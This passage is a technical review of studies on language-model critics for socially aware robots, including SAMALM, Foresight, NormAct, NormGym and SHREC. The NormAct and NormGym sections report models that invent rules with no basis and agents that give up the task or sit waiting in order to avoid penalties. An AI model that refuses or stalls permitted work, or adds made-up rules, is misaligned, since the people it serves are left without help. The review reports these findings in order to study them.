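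Equal low scores cause a different problem. If all three robots score 40, the fused score is also 40. No robot is below it, so under the rule no actor generates a new velocity. The published algorithm has no limit on the number of rounds, so it would repeat until a critic happened to change a score.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The formulas in the paper differ from the version above, and anyone rebuilding SAMALM from them would need to make some corrections:

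- **The scores.** The paper writes the penalties as negative numbers and then subtracts them from 100. The third robot would score 160 instead of 40. The paper also gives 100 as the maximum, so the penalties should be added.
- **The maximum entropy.** The paper gives this as log(1/N), which is negative. The correct value is log N. With the printed sign, the weight in the example becomes −0.95 and the fused score about 49, and better local scores would lower it.
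- **The entropy.** The formulas add up the entropy over the robots twice. With three robots this makes it three times too large, unless the scaling constant in the formula cancels it out.

Even after these corrections, the method fails when a score is negative. If six people are almost touching a robot and are still there a few steps later, the local penalties can add up to 105, for a score of −5. The robot's share of the total is then negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Setting a minimum score slightly above zero would fix this. These may all be errors in the write-up, not the code, in which case the test results are still valid.

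### What the simulations found

Wang and colleagues ran each version on the same 50 simulated cases. A case counted as a success if the robots reached their goals without a collision or a timeout. The table lists each version's success rate, then its social score, with GPT-4o in every role.

| Setting | One model controls all robots | One actor per robot, no critics | Actors and critics |
|---|---|---|---|
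| 5 people, 3 robots, 90° view | 32 / 27 | 56 / 47 | 68 / 72 |
| 5 people, 3 robots, 360° view | 26 / 15 | 52 / 42 | 70 / 69 |
| 10 people, 5 robots, 360° view | 2 / 0 | 18 / 15 | 30 / 25 |

Adding the critics raised success in every setting. In the first, successes rose from 28 to 34 out of 50, which could easily be luck. Across all three settings, they rose from 63 to 84 out of 150, which is less likely to be chance. Giving each robot its own actor raised success more (16 to 26 percentage points) than adding the critics did (12 to 18 points). As with CRISP, the version with critics also got extra attempts, and no version got them without criticism.

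The choice of model mattered at least as much as the loop. When one model controlled all the robots in the first setting, GPT-4 succeeded in 6% of cases and GPT-4o in 32%.

Even with GPT-4o and the critics, 30% is low for robots sharing a hall with ten people. The same laboratory had already done far better with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. In *Multi-Robot Cooperative Socially-Aware Navigation Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 95 and a social score of 91 with ten people and five robots. The test cases were different, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The older planner needed ten million training steps in the simulator, whereas SAMALM needed none.

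The social score is weaker evidence than its name suggests. It goes back to *NaviSTAR* (2023), where travel time counts for 35% and closeness to people for 65%, with a further adjustment for failed runs. The closeness part uses a discomfort distance of 0.45 meters, which is also the distance SAMALM's checklist enforces for a wheeled robot. Because the score rewards robots for keeping the distance the critics already require, robots that follow the checklist better will score higher whether or not people would find them more polite.

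No people rated SAMALM's robots, and the pedestrians were simulated. Collecting human ratings doesn't require a large study. *NaviSTAR* had eight participants walk near a real robot and rate how comfortable and natural its movement was.

### Advice as a cost for the planner

SAMALM's language models set each robot's velocity directly, which would be difficult outside a simulator. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao, 2026) puts the delay of a vision-language model at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, but a robot's motion controller usually needs to update about ten times a second. A wheeled robot moving at SAMALM's preferred speed would travel more than a meter during a one-second delay.

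An earlier system, VLM-Social-Nav, left control to a conventional planner and used the model only for advice. Song, Liang and colleagues described it in 2024 in *Socially Aware Robot Navigation through Scoring Using Vision-Language Models*. Like the café robot, it calls the model only when a fast detector picks up something relevant, in this case a person, a gesture or a door. GPT-4V then receives the camera image, the robot's current speed and some rules of etiquette, such as passing on the right. Its output has a fixed format, for example "Move right with slowing down."

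Software converts the answer into a recommended speed v* and turning rate u*. The planner considers many possible movements, each with a speed v and a turning rate u, and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

Cost = α × goal cost + β × obstacle cost + γ × social cost

Social cost = w₁ × |v − v*| + w₂ × |u − u*|

The further a movement is from the advice, the more the planner penalizes it. The planner penalizes obstacles separately, so the advice can't make it ignore them. This is only part of a self-critique loop, because the model recommends a movement without seeing what the planner was going to do.

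Song and colleagues tested the system on a real TurtleBot in four situations, with 15 runs of each method in each situation. They report an improvement of at least 36.37% in average success rate. Almost all of this comes from one situation, in which a person signaled the robot to stop. The robot stopped every time with VLM-Social-Nav and never with the planner alone, which had only a laser scanner and could not detect gestures. In the other three situations, the planner alone succeeded in 100%, 93% and 100% of runs.

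The ratings are more informative, although they come from a very small sample. In each situation, five people walked past the robot and rated it on a five-point scale. VLM-Social-Nav averaged between 4.04 and 4.35, compared with 3.38 to 3.99 for the planner alone. It also had fewer collisions in all four situations.

VLM-Social-Nav did worse in later tests with more people. Fang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From Obstacles to Etiquette*, rebuilt it on a four-legged Spot robot and ran it three times in each of four staged scenes. In two of the scenes, it failed to reach the goal within 90 seconds. When two people walked together talking, with a third nearby, the robot stopped and turned on the spot in front of a pedestrian. It spent no time in the space between the people talking, and the study used this time as one of its measures of good behavior. A critic that relied on this measure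 would have approved the robot's behavior even though it was blocking someone's way.

In Fang and colleagues' own system, a planner draws three to six complete, collision-free routes on the camera image, and a small vision-language model picks the one that least disturbs what people are doing. In the same scenes, the system reached every goal and never entered a marked social zone, such as the space between a photographer and the person posing.

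The planner probably contributed to this result by predicting where people will walk over the next 2.4 seconds. In a separate test on ten scenes, 39% of the paths it drew without this prediction cut through a group, compared with 9% of those it drew with it. Both figures are for paths that no model had yet judged.

### Several acceptable actions

When someone is standing in a corridor, stopping and going around may both be fine, so there isn't always one best route for a robot to choose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for such cases in *MAction-SocialNav*, using 789 images of places such as malls, streets and campuses. For each image, human annotators ranked whichever of six actions were acceptable: forward, forward-left, forward-right, turn left, turn right and stop. They first ruled out anything that would cause a collision, then favored a comfortable distance from people,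 and finally progress towards the goal.

The team trained a small vision-language model with two billion parameters to produce such rankings. Under its prompt, the model must draft an answer, score it for safety and social behavior, revise it until the score reaches 90, and output only the final answer. The prompt also includes an instruction to compete against other AI models.

Self-critique alone made little difference. On the 79 test images, it increased acceptable first choices from 58 to 62, while the share of listed actions that were unacceptable barely changed, from 30.6% to 30.3%. Adding the competitive prompt lowered that share to 26.4%, but acceptable first choices fell to 60. When the team repeated the comparison on six random splits of the data, the full prompt raised the rate of acceptable first choices from 82.3% to 83.1%, a gain far smaller than the variation between splits.

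One likely reason is that the model doesn't write down a draft or a score. A language model does much of its reasoning through the text it produces, so a loop that leaves no text may hardly happen at all, and nobody can check whether it did. In SAMALM, by contrast, a developer can read the critic's reasons and see whether the next velocity reflects them.

MAction-SocialNav did much better than GPT-4o and Claude, but partly because it had learned how long the annotators' lists were. The annotators listed 1.81 actions on average, and the model listed 1.53. GPT-4o and Claude had no training on the dataset and listed between 2.67 and 5.22 actions on average, depending on the prompt, so most of their lists included something unacceptable. No robot has yet acted on these rankings. The dataset may be more useful than the prompt, because a critic tested on it would not lose points for approving a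 second reasonable action.

### A loop trained on human preferences

*Foresight*, a 2026 system by Zhang, Qi and colleagues, trains one small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to draw a path, critique it and revise it. Given an instruction such as "go to the building's entrance," the model draws a path of ten points on the camera image. It then either accepts the path or identifies up to two points to fix, with reasons, and redraws it. Another network converts the final path into movements on the ground.

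Training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from expert paths and from criticisms written by Gemini 3.1 Flash.
2. One person ranks five possible paths for each of 1,150 examples, and a reward model learns to predict these rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning favors rounds of criticism and revision that end in a better path. The reward model counts for 80% of the reward and closeness to the expert's path for 20%.

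Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight on a Spot robot in six places, with four trials in each. Foresight succeeded in 20 of the 24 trials, and the strongest competitor, Alpamayo, in 11. They report this difference as 37% higher task success, meaning percentage points. Alpamayo reasons about the scene before it draws a path but doesn't revise the path afterwards. They also report 52% fewer interventions than the best existing methods, a drop from roughly 1.9 per mission to 0.95.

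Tests of Foresight with parts removed give some of the best evidence so far that the loop itself helps. Without revision or reinforcement learning, the robot succeeded in 9 of 24 trials. With revision alone it succeeded in 15, and with both it succeeded in 20. The sample is small, but the trials used a real robot, and success did not depend on a critic's opinion.

However, none of the trials tested how the robot behaved towards people. Two of the places required it to understand signs, two to notice structures such as ramps, and two to find a way around a blockage. The critic's instructions mention collisions, progress towards the goal, walkable ground and unrealistic movements, but not personal space, queues or giving way. Some of the training data came from SCAND, a collection of recordings of people steering robots politely through crowds, so the model may have learned some polite behaviour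 from it. But the reinforcement learning used only Foresight's own recordings, and Zhang and colleagues describe their experiments as mainly in static environments. The 37% therefore shows that the loop can help a robot find its way, but not whether it would make the robot more considerate.

*Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026) describes a similar loop that requires no training. A model previews what the robot would see after an action and may revise the action before the robot takes it. The robot's task is also to reach a destination.

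Training Foresight's loop for social behavior would be fairly simple in principle. The annotator could rank paths through scenes with people in them, and the reward model would learn from those rankings in the same way. But one person's rankings would be a much less reliable guide to manners than to finding a door, so the training would need more annotators.

Two other problems would remain. Late in training, the actor began to ignore the criticisms even though the reward was still rising. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its first paths had become good enough to need no revision, and they suggest penalizing it for ignoring the critic. The method is also slow, since one round of drawing and criticism takes 3.05 seconds on the robot's own computer. A person walking at a normal pace covers about four meters in that time and may already have passed the robot before it has planned a path around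 them.

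## How a robot works out which social norm applies

SAMALM's critics enforce a checklist of norms that its designers wrote. No checklist covers every place a robot might enter, so in most of them the robot's model has to work out which norm applies.

A robot needs three abilities to follow a social norm. Suppose a friend asks it to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom with the door open. The robot needs to know that visitors don't enter other people's bedrooms without permission, recognize that this room is a bedroom and so the norm applies, and change its action accordingly, for example by telling the friend where the ball is instead of fetching it. A model that can explain the norm may still send the robot into the bedroom.

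Many benchmarks test only whether a model can recognize or explain a norm. *EgoNormia* (2025), for example, tests models with questions about appropriate behavior in first-person videos, but doesn't require them to carry out a task.

### Norms that nobody mentions

*NormAct* has the model act in simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven types of task. The bedroom scene is one type, and others include crossing a road, asking a stranger for directions and mopping a floor. The model sees the scene from the robot's viewpoint, with each usable object numbered, and builds a plan from 18 actions such as knocking on a door, speaking to someone or waiting.

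One set of rules checks whether the actions reached the goal, and another checks whether they followed the norm. A good explanation gets no credit if the actions are rude. Every scene has at least one solution that passes both checks.

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted all 550 scenes under three conditions. The instruction gave only the goal in the first, added a broad reminder such as "Please follow traffic rules" in the second, and stated the rule, such as using the crosswalk, in the third. Each percentage in the table is out of the 1,650 trials in that condition.

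| Hint | Norm followed | Norm followed and goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 20.3 |
| Category | 43.9 | 34.5 |
| Stated rule | 63.8 | 50.6 |

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, far more often than they followed the norm. In 779 trials, nearly half, they reached the goal by breaking the norm.

The category hint doesn't state the rule, so in the trials it improved, the models must have already known the rule but not used it without the hint. In the bedroom scenes, for example, compliance rose from 0.7% with no hint to 16.7% with a reminder about privacy and 71.3% with the rule itself.

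Compliance varied widely between tasks. Without a hint, the models avoided interrupting a conversation in 68.7% of trials, but they never put the mop back or washed a used dish. Both norms require an extra step after the goal is complete, which may be why the models missed them. For road crossing, compliance only rose from 37.3% with no hint to 38.7% with an explicit instruction to use the crosswalk, so ignorance of the rule can't explain most of those failures.

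### Missing knowledge or missing evidence

The researchers then kept Gemini 3 Pro as the planner and varied the kind of help it received:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Goal reached (%) | Norm followed (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| Retrieved general norms | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Category hint | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Hint written by a small model | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |
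| Description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Stated rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |

The retrieved norms came from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 norms for everyday situations. Software searched it using the task, the visible objects and the location, and gave the planner the five best matches, which barely helped. The human-written descriptions included facts such as a marked crossing on the road or a line of people at a pickup point, but not the norm itself. They still raised compliance almost as much as stating the norm did.

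The most likely explanation is that Gemini had learned the norms but missed the facts that made them relevant. But two features of the test weaken the comparison. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have failed even if retrieval is a good idea. Some descriptions also contained more than facts. The bedroom description included an instruction to consider whether to enter, which comes close to stating the norm.

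NormPredictor, a small model based on Qwen3-VL-2B, writes a hint from the image and the goal. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes. The researchers trained it on 1,100 generated images covering the same eleven types of task as the test, so it might do much worse with an unfamiliar norm. When they withheld the image from NormPredictor, compliance was still 36.7%, well above the 21.6% with no help, so some of its benefit came from associating each goal with a norm.

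A description of the scene isn't always enough for a robot to work out which norm applies. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, gave language models short written scenes in which someone asks for an object, such as "the mug," when several are nearby. The expected choice is a clean mug if the person is serving drinks and a dirty one if they are cleaning up. GPT-4.1 made the expected choice in 57.0% of 9,000 scenes, even though the dirty mugs were identified in the text. With a more formal description of the scene and a list of the norms used in the test, it reached 99.6%. The formal description alone raised the score only to 59.6%, so nearly all the improvement came from the list.

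These scenes also mentioned irrelevant objects such as pens and notebooks, whereas the people who wrote the descriptions for *NormAct* had already picked out what mattered. Picking out those details is probably a large part of noticing a norm. The list of norms in *NormAct* was also short and relevant, unlike five entries from a huge, unchecked collection.

The 99.6% measures agreement with the researchers' rules more than with people. Abrams and colleagues showed similar scenes to 210 people, kept the 51 in which the expected object got or tied for the most votes, and generated the 9,000 scenes from those. Even in those 51, only 31.1% to 64.7% of answers, depending on the norm, named the expected object alone. GPT-4.1's 57.0% without the list falls within that range, so some of its apparent errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous request.

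Whether retrieved norms help also depends on the model. In *RobotEQ*, a benchmark of robot behavior, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) wrote a small set of documents about social norms, had experts review them, and supplied the relevant one with each question. This raised the score of Doubao-Seed-1.6-Flash, a cheaper model, from 60.3 to 69.2 out of 100. GPT-5.5 scored 72.4 without the documents and 72.2 with them. A norm library may therefore help a robot that runs a small model on its own computer. For a stronger model, it would probably be more useful to work on finding the relevant facts.

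### When the norm gets in the way of the goal

Once a model has noticed a norm, it still has to find a way to follow it and finish the job. In *NormAct*, this became a more common problem as the hints became more explicit. GPT-4o-mini sorted the failures by cause, with these results as percentages of all trials:

| Cause of failure | No hint | Category hint | Stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not recognize the norm | 47.3 | 32.8 | 12.5 |
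| Gave up the goal for the norm, or the norm for the goal | 6.8 | 18.0 | 21.9 |
| All failures, including other causes | 79.7 | 65.5 | 49.4 |

Some of this rise is expected, because a model can't weigh a norm it hasn't identified. The labels are also approximate. One of the researchers checked 120 of them with GPT-4o-mini's answers in view and agreed with 97.

The scores for individual tasks show the same conflict without relying on those labels. When the agent was lost and needed directions, stating the rule against interrupting raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7%. But the share of trials in which it both complied and asked someone for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half the trials with the rule, the agent interrupted nobody and never asked for directions, although someone nearby was free to talk.

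The bedroom task shows a large gap between recognizing a norm and acting on it. NormPredictor identified the right norm in 94% of those scenes, but Gemini both followed the norm and helped find the ball in only 16%.

If the critic in a self-critique loop comments only on manners, the easiest way for the robot to satisfy it is often to do nothing, which is no use to someone who needs help. The critic should therefore also check whether the revised plan still reaches the goal, and suggest a polite way to get there, such as approaching the person who isn't in a conversation.

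### What this means for a critic

*NormAct*'s results suggest that a model that follows social norms poorly when acting could still be a useful critic. An actor given a task may never consider manners, whereas a critic is explicitly prompted to consider them. The critic's prompt is therefore more like the category hint, which raised compliance by 19 points. However, *NormAct* did not test a critique loop, in which a model judges a finished plan and a planner revises it in response.

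The comparison isn't exact, because the hint gave the right kind of norm for each scene, while a prompt like CRISP's contains a more general question about whether the behavior is socially appropriate. On the other hand, a critic can see what the robot did or plans to do. If the plan takes the robot through a bedroom door, the door is hard to overlook. The critic is more likely to miss something the robot failed to do, such as returning the mop, because nothing in the plan draws attention to it.

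Because descriptions of the relevant facts worked so well, the critic might judge better if it first listed who is present, what they are doing, who owns the objects involved, and what state the robot will leave those objects in. People wrote the original descriptions, so a developer would need to test whether the critic's own lists also help.

Fang, Lian and colleagues found that simply asking a model whether an action is proper doesn't solve the problem. They showed models 1,812 generated and 223 real images from a robot's viewpoint and asked about particular actions, each of which at least three people had judged. The score averages performance on proper and improper actions, so a model can't do well by approving everything. GPT-5.5 did best with 73.9, compared with 89.6 for people.

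It sometimes favored too much intervention and sometimes too little, compared with the annotators. It approved of the robot using its body to block children from dangerous medicines, where the annotators wanted a gentler response. When a couple fell silent after quarreling in a counseling session, it judged that the robot should keep still, but the annotators thought the robot could fetch tissues or offer water. A critic that makes this second kind of error would make a hesitant robot even less likely to help.

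Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored slightly below Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro, so developers should repeat the social tests when they upgrade the critic's model. The annotators also judged still images, which leave out tone of voice and what happened a moment earlier. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a successor, addresses behavior that suits a particular person.

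### Learning an unfamiliar norm from penalties

Some norms are local, so a model can't learn them in advance. A care home, for example, may have its own customs about who changes the television channel or how residents line up for snacks. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could learn such norms from the people around them in simple simulated places such as a café or a library.

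A newcomer joins a group of simulated agents and has its own task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The group follows one of 50 norms, but nobody tells the newcomer which. The norms are deliberately arbitrary so that a model can't recall them from its training. One allows people to leave only by the left door, another allows movement only on even-numbered turns, and several require an oddly shaped queue. Breaking the norm is always physically possible, but everyone sees a red cross on the offender for one turn.

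The test has two stages:

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. After each step, it writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is, from 0 to 1. At least one other agent breaks the norm during this time, so there is something to learn from.
2. The newcomer takes its last guess into new trials, three in the café and three in another place, and can't revise it. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores it will fail.

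A trial counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the task without any violations. The table gives the success rates as percentages.

| Newcomer | In the café | In a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B, the best small model | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0 | 88.0 |

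The human figure reflects the best performance on each norm, not the average, because Li and colleagues wanted to show that the tasks were possible. Fifty people took part, covering 25 of the norms.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was given the norm, so most of its difficulty was in learning the norm. In the mug test, a list of familiar norms was enough to produce almost perfect choices, but in this test the model had to work out the norm from evidence, and it used much of that evidence poorly.

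The models improved their guesses most after being penalized themselves, less after seeing another agent penalized, and hardly at all after seeing agents behave correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that agents must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without being penalized, but the model changed its guess only when it was penalized itself. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or by combining this with learning from their own mistakes.

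Learning only from its own mistakes is a serious weakness for a robot, because it has to annoy someone to learn anything and learns nothing from people behaving normally, which is most of what it will see. Real disapproval is also harder to detect than a red cross, as in the café study by Bu and colleagues.

The models also added rules that didn't exist. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly worked out the shape of a queue but invented areas that agents had to avoid. Across all its final guesses, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% only repeated the task instructions. A critic that used such a list would object to harmless behavior.

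The confidence scores might have helped separate good guesses from bad ones, but Li and colleagues don't report whether the more confident guesses were more often right. A developer would need to know that before using the scores to decide when a robot should wait or ask.

At least in a small model, getting better at judging other agents' behavior doesn't automatically improve the model's own behavior. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether another agent's move broke the group's norm. On norms it had not seen in training, its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but when it became the newcomer itself, it still never succeeded. Training it both to judge moves and to choose its own raised its success rate to 13.7%.

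Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. Without penalties for norm violations or collisions, a conventional reinforcement-learning agent completed every task in the café, though it usually broke the norm. With penalties for both, its task score fell to 10.7%, and it spent more than half its steps waiting. Its rate of norm-abiding success rose only from 6.7% to 8.0%.

### Whose norms the robot follows

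Someone has to decide what counts as correct in all these tests. The annotators for *RobotEQ* all had advanced degrees and a background in AI, and Fang, Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the group lacked cultural diversity. A critic with a perfect score would match that group's judgments about good manners, which may differ from those in a hospital ward in another country.

In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*, Ren and Belpaeme (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o describe touches on the forearm or hand that would express twelve emotions. The prompts specified a Chinese context, a Belgian context or neither. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap on the back of the hand, and one Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm. Ninety people read the descriptions, chose the emotion they thought each touch expressed, and said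 whether it was appropriate.

The Chinese and Belgian groups each recognized six of the twelve emotions more often than chance from touches for their own culture. From touches for the other culture, the Belgians recognized one and the Chinese two. Participants were also more likely to object to touches for the other culture. When a robot touched a person, Belgian participants called 29.3% of the Belgian versions inappropriate and 39.5% of the Chinese ones. Chinese participants called 29.3% of the Chinese versions inappropriate and 34.6% of the Belgian ones.

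Who was touching whom also mattered, even when the touches were for the participants' own culture. Both groups rejected only about 12% of these touches when a person touched a robot. A critic for a robot that touches people needs to know the direction of the touch and the person's background, although assuming someone's preferences from their nationality would create new errors. The study is limited evidence about real contact, since nobody felt a touch and all the questionnaires were in English. It also had no critic, so it doesn't show whether a model could have caught the mismatches.

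A developer can also ask the people the robot will work with. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, proposed a way of doing this before language models became common in robotics. They define a norm as

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C the context and A the action. D_f is how strongly people demand or forbid the action, from −1 for the strongest prohibition to +1 for the strongest requirement. P is how widely people comply. Demand separates a norm from a habit. Many people put milk in their coffee without insisting that others do the same, but they do expect others to queue for coffee.

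The method begins with two surveys. In a trial of the first, 80 people looked at pictures of places such as a library or a beach and had a minute to type what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. In the second, 100 people saw a picture with a series of possible norms and answered yes or no to each.

People often listed different things in the first survey, but in the second almost all of them recognized the common requirements for each place. Like the models, they found it easier to confirm a norm than to produce one unprompted. The requirements were also very specific to their setting. Of the 80 most common ones across eight places, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 most common prohibitions. This suggests that a robot could narrow its search considerably by recognizing where it is.

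The survey results form a starting set of norms, which people then correct in a game. The robot proposes what it would do in a situation, and members of the community respond. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistake, each needing a different correction. The robot may lack a norm ("you also have to ask the doctor"), misread the situation ("this isn't the patient's room"), or give a norm the wrong strength ("announcing yourself matters more than being quick").

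A robot can also use these strengths to handle conflicts between a norm and a goal. It treats efficiency as another norm, with a mild strength such as 0.3. If waiting in line has a strength of 0.8 (a figure invented for illustration), the robot waits, because pushing in would violate the stronger norm. In an emergency, an even stronger norm could outweigh waiting in line. This gives a critic a reason to accept a small discourtesy when the alternative is worse, and a developer can inspect the numbers behind its decision.

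Malle and colleagues had not yet tested the full system when they published it. Their first survey used people recruited online, so a hospital would need to repeat the process with its own staff and patients, and again as its norms change.

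## How well model critics judge a robot's social conduct

A critic can know the right norm and still misjudge what happened between a robot and a person. Its judgments need validity, which is how closely they match the views of the people affected, and reliability, which is how closely they match each other when the critic judges the same behavior again. A critic that scored greetings by the brightness of the picture would be reliable but not valid, because its scores would be almost the same every time but would have nothing to do with manners.

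Researchers often measure reliability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = V_b / (V_b + V_w)

Here V_b is how much scores vary between conversations, and V_w is how much they vary when someone rates the same conversation again. An ICC of 1 means the repeated ratings are identical. The usual measure of validity is the correlation r between the critic's scores and people's, or the share of correct answers if the question is yes or no. Reliability sets a ceiling on validity:

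Highest possible r = √(reliability of the critic × reliability of the people's ratings)

Unreliability limits how valid a model critic's judgments can be, but even a reliable critic can have no validity. Asking a critic the same question ten times and averaging the answers reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes it makes every time.

People's ratings are often not very reliable either. Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, had three doctoral researchers watch videos of 25 older adults in Sweden talking to a Furhat robot and rate how much each person enjoyed it. The raters had spent four hours agreeing on a scale, but the intraclass correlation (ICC) was only 0.48 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of all three. We should therefore expect even a perfect critic's scores to have a correlation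 of only about 0.69 with one of these raters' scores, or 0.85 with their average.

The raters' scores also differed from the older adults' own. The correlation with each person's average self-rating was 0.36, which was not statistically significant. One participant talked about having seen UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they thought they had. The participant fidgeted, looked at the researchers and twice asked to change the subject. The raters scored the conversation low, but the participant rated it highly, perhaps out of politeness to the researchers. A critic tested only against outside observers may therefore learn to agree with them and still misjudge the experience of the person in the conversation, although that person's own report is imperfect evidence too.

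### Good judgment from text, poor judgment from video

In 2024, models judged robot behavior fairly well from descriptions in words and much worse from video. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues repeated three earlier user studies with language models in place of the participants (*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, 2024). In one of the original studies, people watched 16 videos of a robot in situations such as dropping a box or driving between two people who were talking, then rated six possible next steps, including apologizing, asking for help and carrying on without comment.

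GPT-4 read a short description of each video, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's. In the second study, which asked how desirable, intentional and surprising a behavior was, the correlation was 0.83. But when a version of GPT-4 with vision received frames and dialogue from the 16 videos, the correlation fell to 0.57. It described only half the videos correctly. It mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp and missed that the robot had forced people to step out of its way.

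Even the figures for text are less impressive than they look, because they compare GPT-4 with the average of many participants. Averaging cancels out individual differences, but a robot deals with one person at a time. A correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high overall. On a five-point scale, GPT-4 rated two behaviors, saying what is happening and saying what the robot will do next, about 1.8 points higher than people did. A critic with this bias could rank behaviors well and still approve far too many if it used a fixed pass mark.

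The third study tested whether people judge the same behavior differently when a robot does it instead of a human. They sometimes do, but GPT-4 mostly gave the robot and the human the same score. The differences between its scores had a correlation with the differences people reported of 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. A critic built on GPT-4 might therefore judge a robot by human standards where people wouldn't.

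Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, tested GPT-4V, a vision-language model, as a critic. They collected 175 videos of household tasks, most of them done with a hand-held grabber that looks like a robot's gripper. The task succeeds in every video, but some show undesirable behavior along the way, such as handing someone scissors with the points towards them. GPT-4V received up to 30 frames from each video and listed anything it judged undesirable.

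The model found 69% of the faults that people had marked, and 62% of its criticisms of the faulty videos were valid. However, it criticized 94% of the faultless videos, usually for things that had not happened, and 93% of the faulty ones. Whether it objected to a video therefore gave a developer no useful information about whether the video contained a fault.

GPT-4 did much better when given a written account of each faulty video, finding and explaining the fault in 110 of 114 cases. The writer of the account had already picked out the important events, much like the people who described the scenes for *NormAct*. In another test, when people told GPT-4V which events in its criticisms had never occurred, the share of valid criticisms rose to 98%, and it wrongly criticized only 2% of the good videos. But it missed more of the faulty videos, because it tended to delete a doubtful criticism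 instead of correcting it.

These results suggested that the models had learned what good behavior was and mainly needed better vision. That explanation now seems incomplete, because in later tests models also did badly when given full transcripts of what people and robots said.

### SHREC: finding errors in real conversations

*Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, presented in July 2026) uses recordings from three earlier studies of people talking with Jibo. In one study, Jibo used ChatGPT to exchange personal stories with people. In the other two, it was a wellbeing coach for students in dormitories and for people at home. The dataset has 403 videos totaling more than 3,500 minutes.

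Three trained undergraduates watched the videos and marked moments where the robot made a social error or handled something well. They recorded the reason and, for errors, what the robot should have done. They also chose which of seven attributes each moment involved, such as emotion, the person's intention, or conversational mechanics (for example, taking turns). This produced 10,353 annotations. When more than one student labeled the same moment, they agreed 91.3% of the time.

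Lee and colleagues turned the annotations into eight tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers on each task, with the best result from any of the 18 models. The 18 models include four versions of GPT-4o that differ in their inputs or prompts.

| Question | Guessing | GPT-4o with images | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a social error? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
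| Was it an error, good conduct or neither? | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Exactly which attributes were involved? | about 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Was more than one attribute involved? | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| What had the person said before the robot spoke? | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| What did the robot say next? | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Why was this an error? | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
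| What should the robot have done instead? | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A critic has to answer the first question before the rest of the loop can proceed, and the models were close to guessing on it. GPT-4o also seems to have given the same answer most of the time. Its F1 score, which drops when a model rarely gives one of the possible answers, was 0.40. If errors made up half the test, a model that ignored the clip and gave one answer about 90% of the time would get the same accuracy and F1 score.

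Better vision alone would probably not have solved this. GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the error question both from transcripts alone and with images added. The students based more of their annotations on speech than on anything they saw, so the transcripts already contained much of the relevant material.

The model critics lacked the precise timing of each interaction. Models that take still images received 15 frames spread evenly over each clip, or one every two seconds for a half-minute clip. The dataset has one frame per second, to match how most vision-language models process video. A short pause, a glance away or an interruption can begin and end between two frames. This matters because conversational mechanics was the most common attribute in the annotations. Lee and colleagues plan to release the videos at 15 frames per second, which would allow a direct test of how much the low frame rate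 hurts the models' performance.

The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Three students labeled the data, rather than the people who had talked to Jibo, so SHREC measures agreement with trained observers. The human scores also came from annotators, and knowing the definitions may have given them an advantage. They still scored only 0.77 on errors and 0.57 when "neither" was an option, so many of these moments are hard to classify.

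The models came much closer to people when they were told that an error had occurred. The best model scored 0.48 at choosing a correction, and people scored 0.54. Choosing a correction is easier than writing one, because the four wrong options came from other clips with different attributes, so both models and people could sometimes find the right one by its topic.

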